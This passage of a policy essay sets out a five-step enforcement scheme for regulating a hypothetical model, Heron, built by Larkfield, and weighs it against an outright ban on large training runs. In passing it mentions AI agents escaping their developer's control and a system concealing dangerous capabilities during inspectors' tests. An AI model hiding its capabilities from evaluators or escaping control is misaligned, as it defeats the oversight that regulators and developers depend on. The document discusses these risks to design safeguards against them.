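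### A five-step scheme for Heron

The scheme below starts at 10²⁵ operations, to allow for more efficient training.

| Step | What Larkfield has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Report a training run before it passes 10²⁵ operations | Daily fine; prison for knowingly hiding the run |
| 2. Testing | Give inspectors access to Heron and its test records | Daily fine, and no release |
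| 3. Agreed repair | Propose a repair and a date for a new test | Civil penalty for missing the date |
| 4. Order | Stop or repair Heron as the order directs | Prison for knowingly disobeying |
| 5. Incapacitation | Surrender the weights and stop training large models | A longer prison term for secretly continuing |

Lying to inspectors is a crime at every step. A developer that registers its runs and doesn't lie to inspectors risks prison only from the fourth step on, and never simply because of what its model can do.

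Suppose Larkfield registers Heron and the inspectors confirm its biology score of 46, which is too close to the legal limit of 50 to settle whether Heron is below it. Larkfield agrees to remove some of Heron's knowledge and repeat the test with four times as many volunteers. If the new score is 44, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that the true value is below 49, so Larkfield may release Heron and the case ends at the third step.

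If Larkfield refuses the new test and announces a release date, the regulator orders it to keep Heron in-house. A chief executive who releases Heron anyway commits a crime, even if Heron later proves harmless, because she prevented anyone from finding out beforehand whether it was dangerous. An engineer who never saw the order is not guilty of this crime.

The scheme depends on the regulator knowing about the training run. Chip sales and electricity use would reveal most large runs, but a distilled model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could avoid every step of the scheme.

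### The objection that this acts too late

Supporters of an outright ban object that a regulator moves up the pyramid only after something has gone wrong, and that the first failure could be an epidemic or a permanent loss of control. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, shares part of this worry even though it supports the FRONTIER Act. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

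A staged scheme can still include an immediate halt at any stage. Braithwaite treated starting at the base as a presumption that regulators may override. If the first test suggested that Heron could guide novices through making a pathogen, the regulator could go straight to the fourth step that day and hold the hearing afterwards. The letter to Anthropic shows that this can be done within days for a model that runs on its developer's computers.

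But the letter came after the models' release. It would have been useless if the weights had been published, so publication has to wait for approval. A halt also requires somebody to notice the danger, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' escape in July 2026. Compulsory pauses would help. The law could require Larkfield to stop training at fixed points, such as 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and continue only after inspectors had tested Heron in isolation.

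These pauses would still fail if a system became dangerous between two of them and concealed it during the tests. Anyone who expects this has good reason to reject the staged scheme, but could support a ban that doesn't require measuring the capability. A legislature could forbid all training runs above a fixed size, such as 10²⁷ operations, with no licences available. A court could apply this limit, though the legislature would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient.
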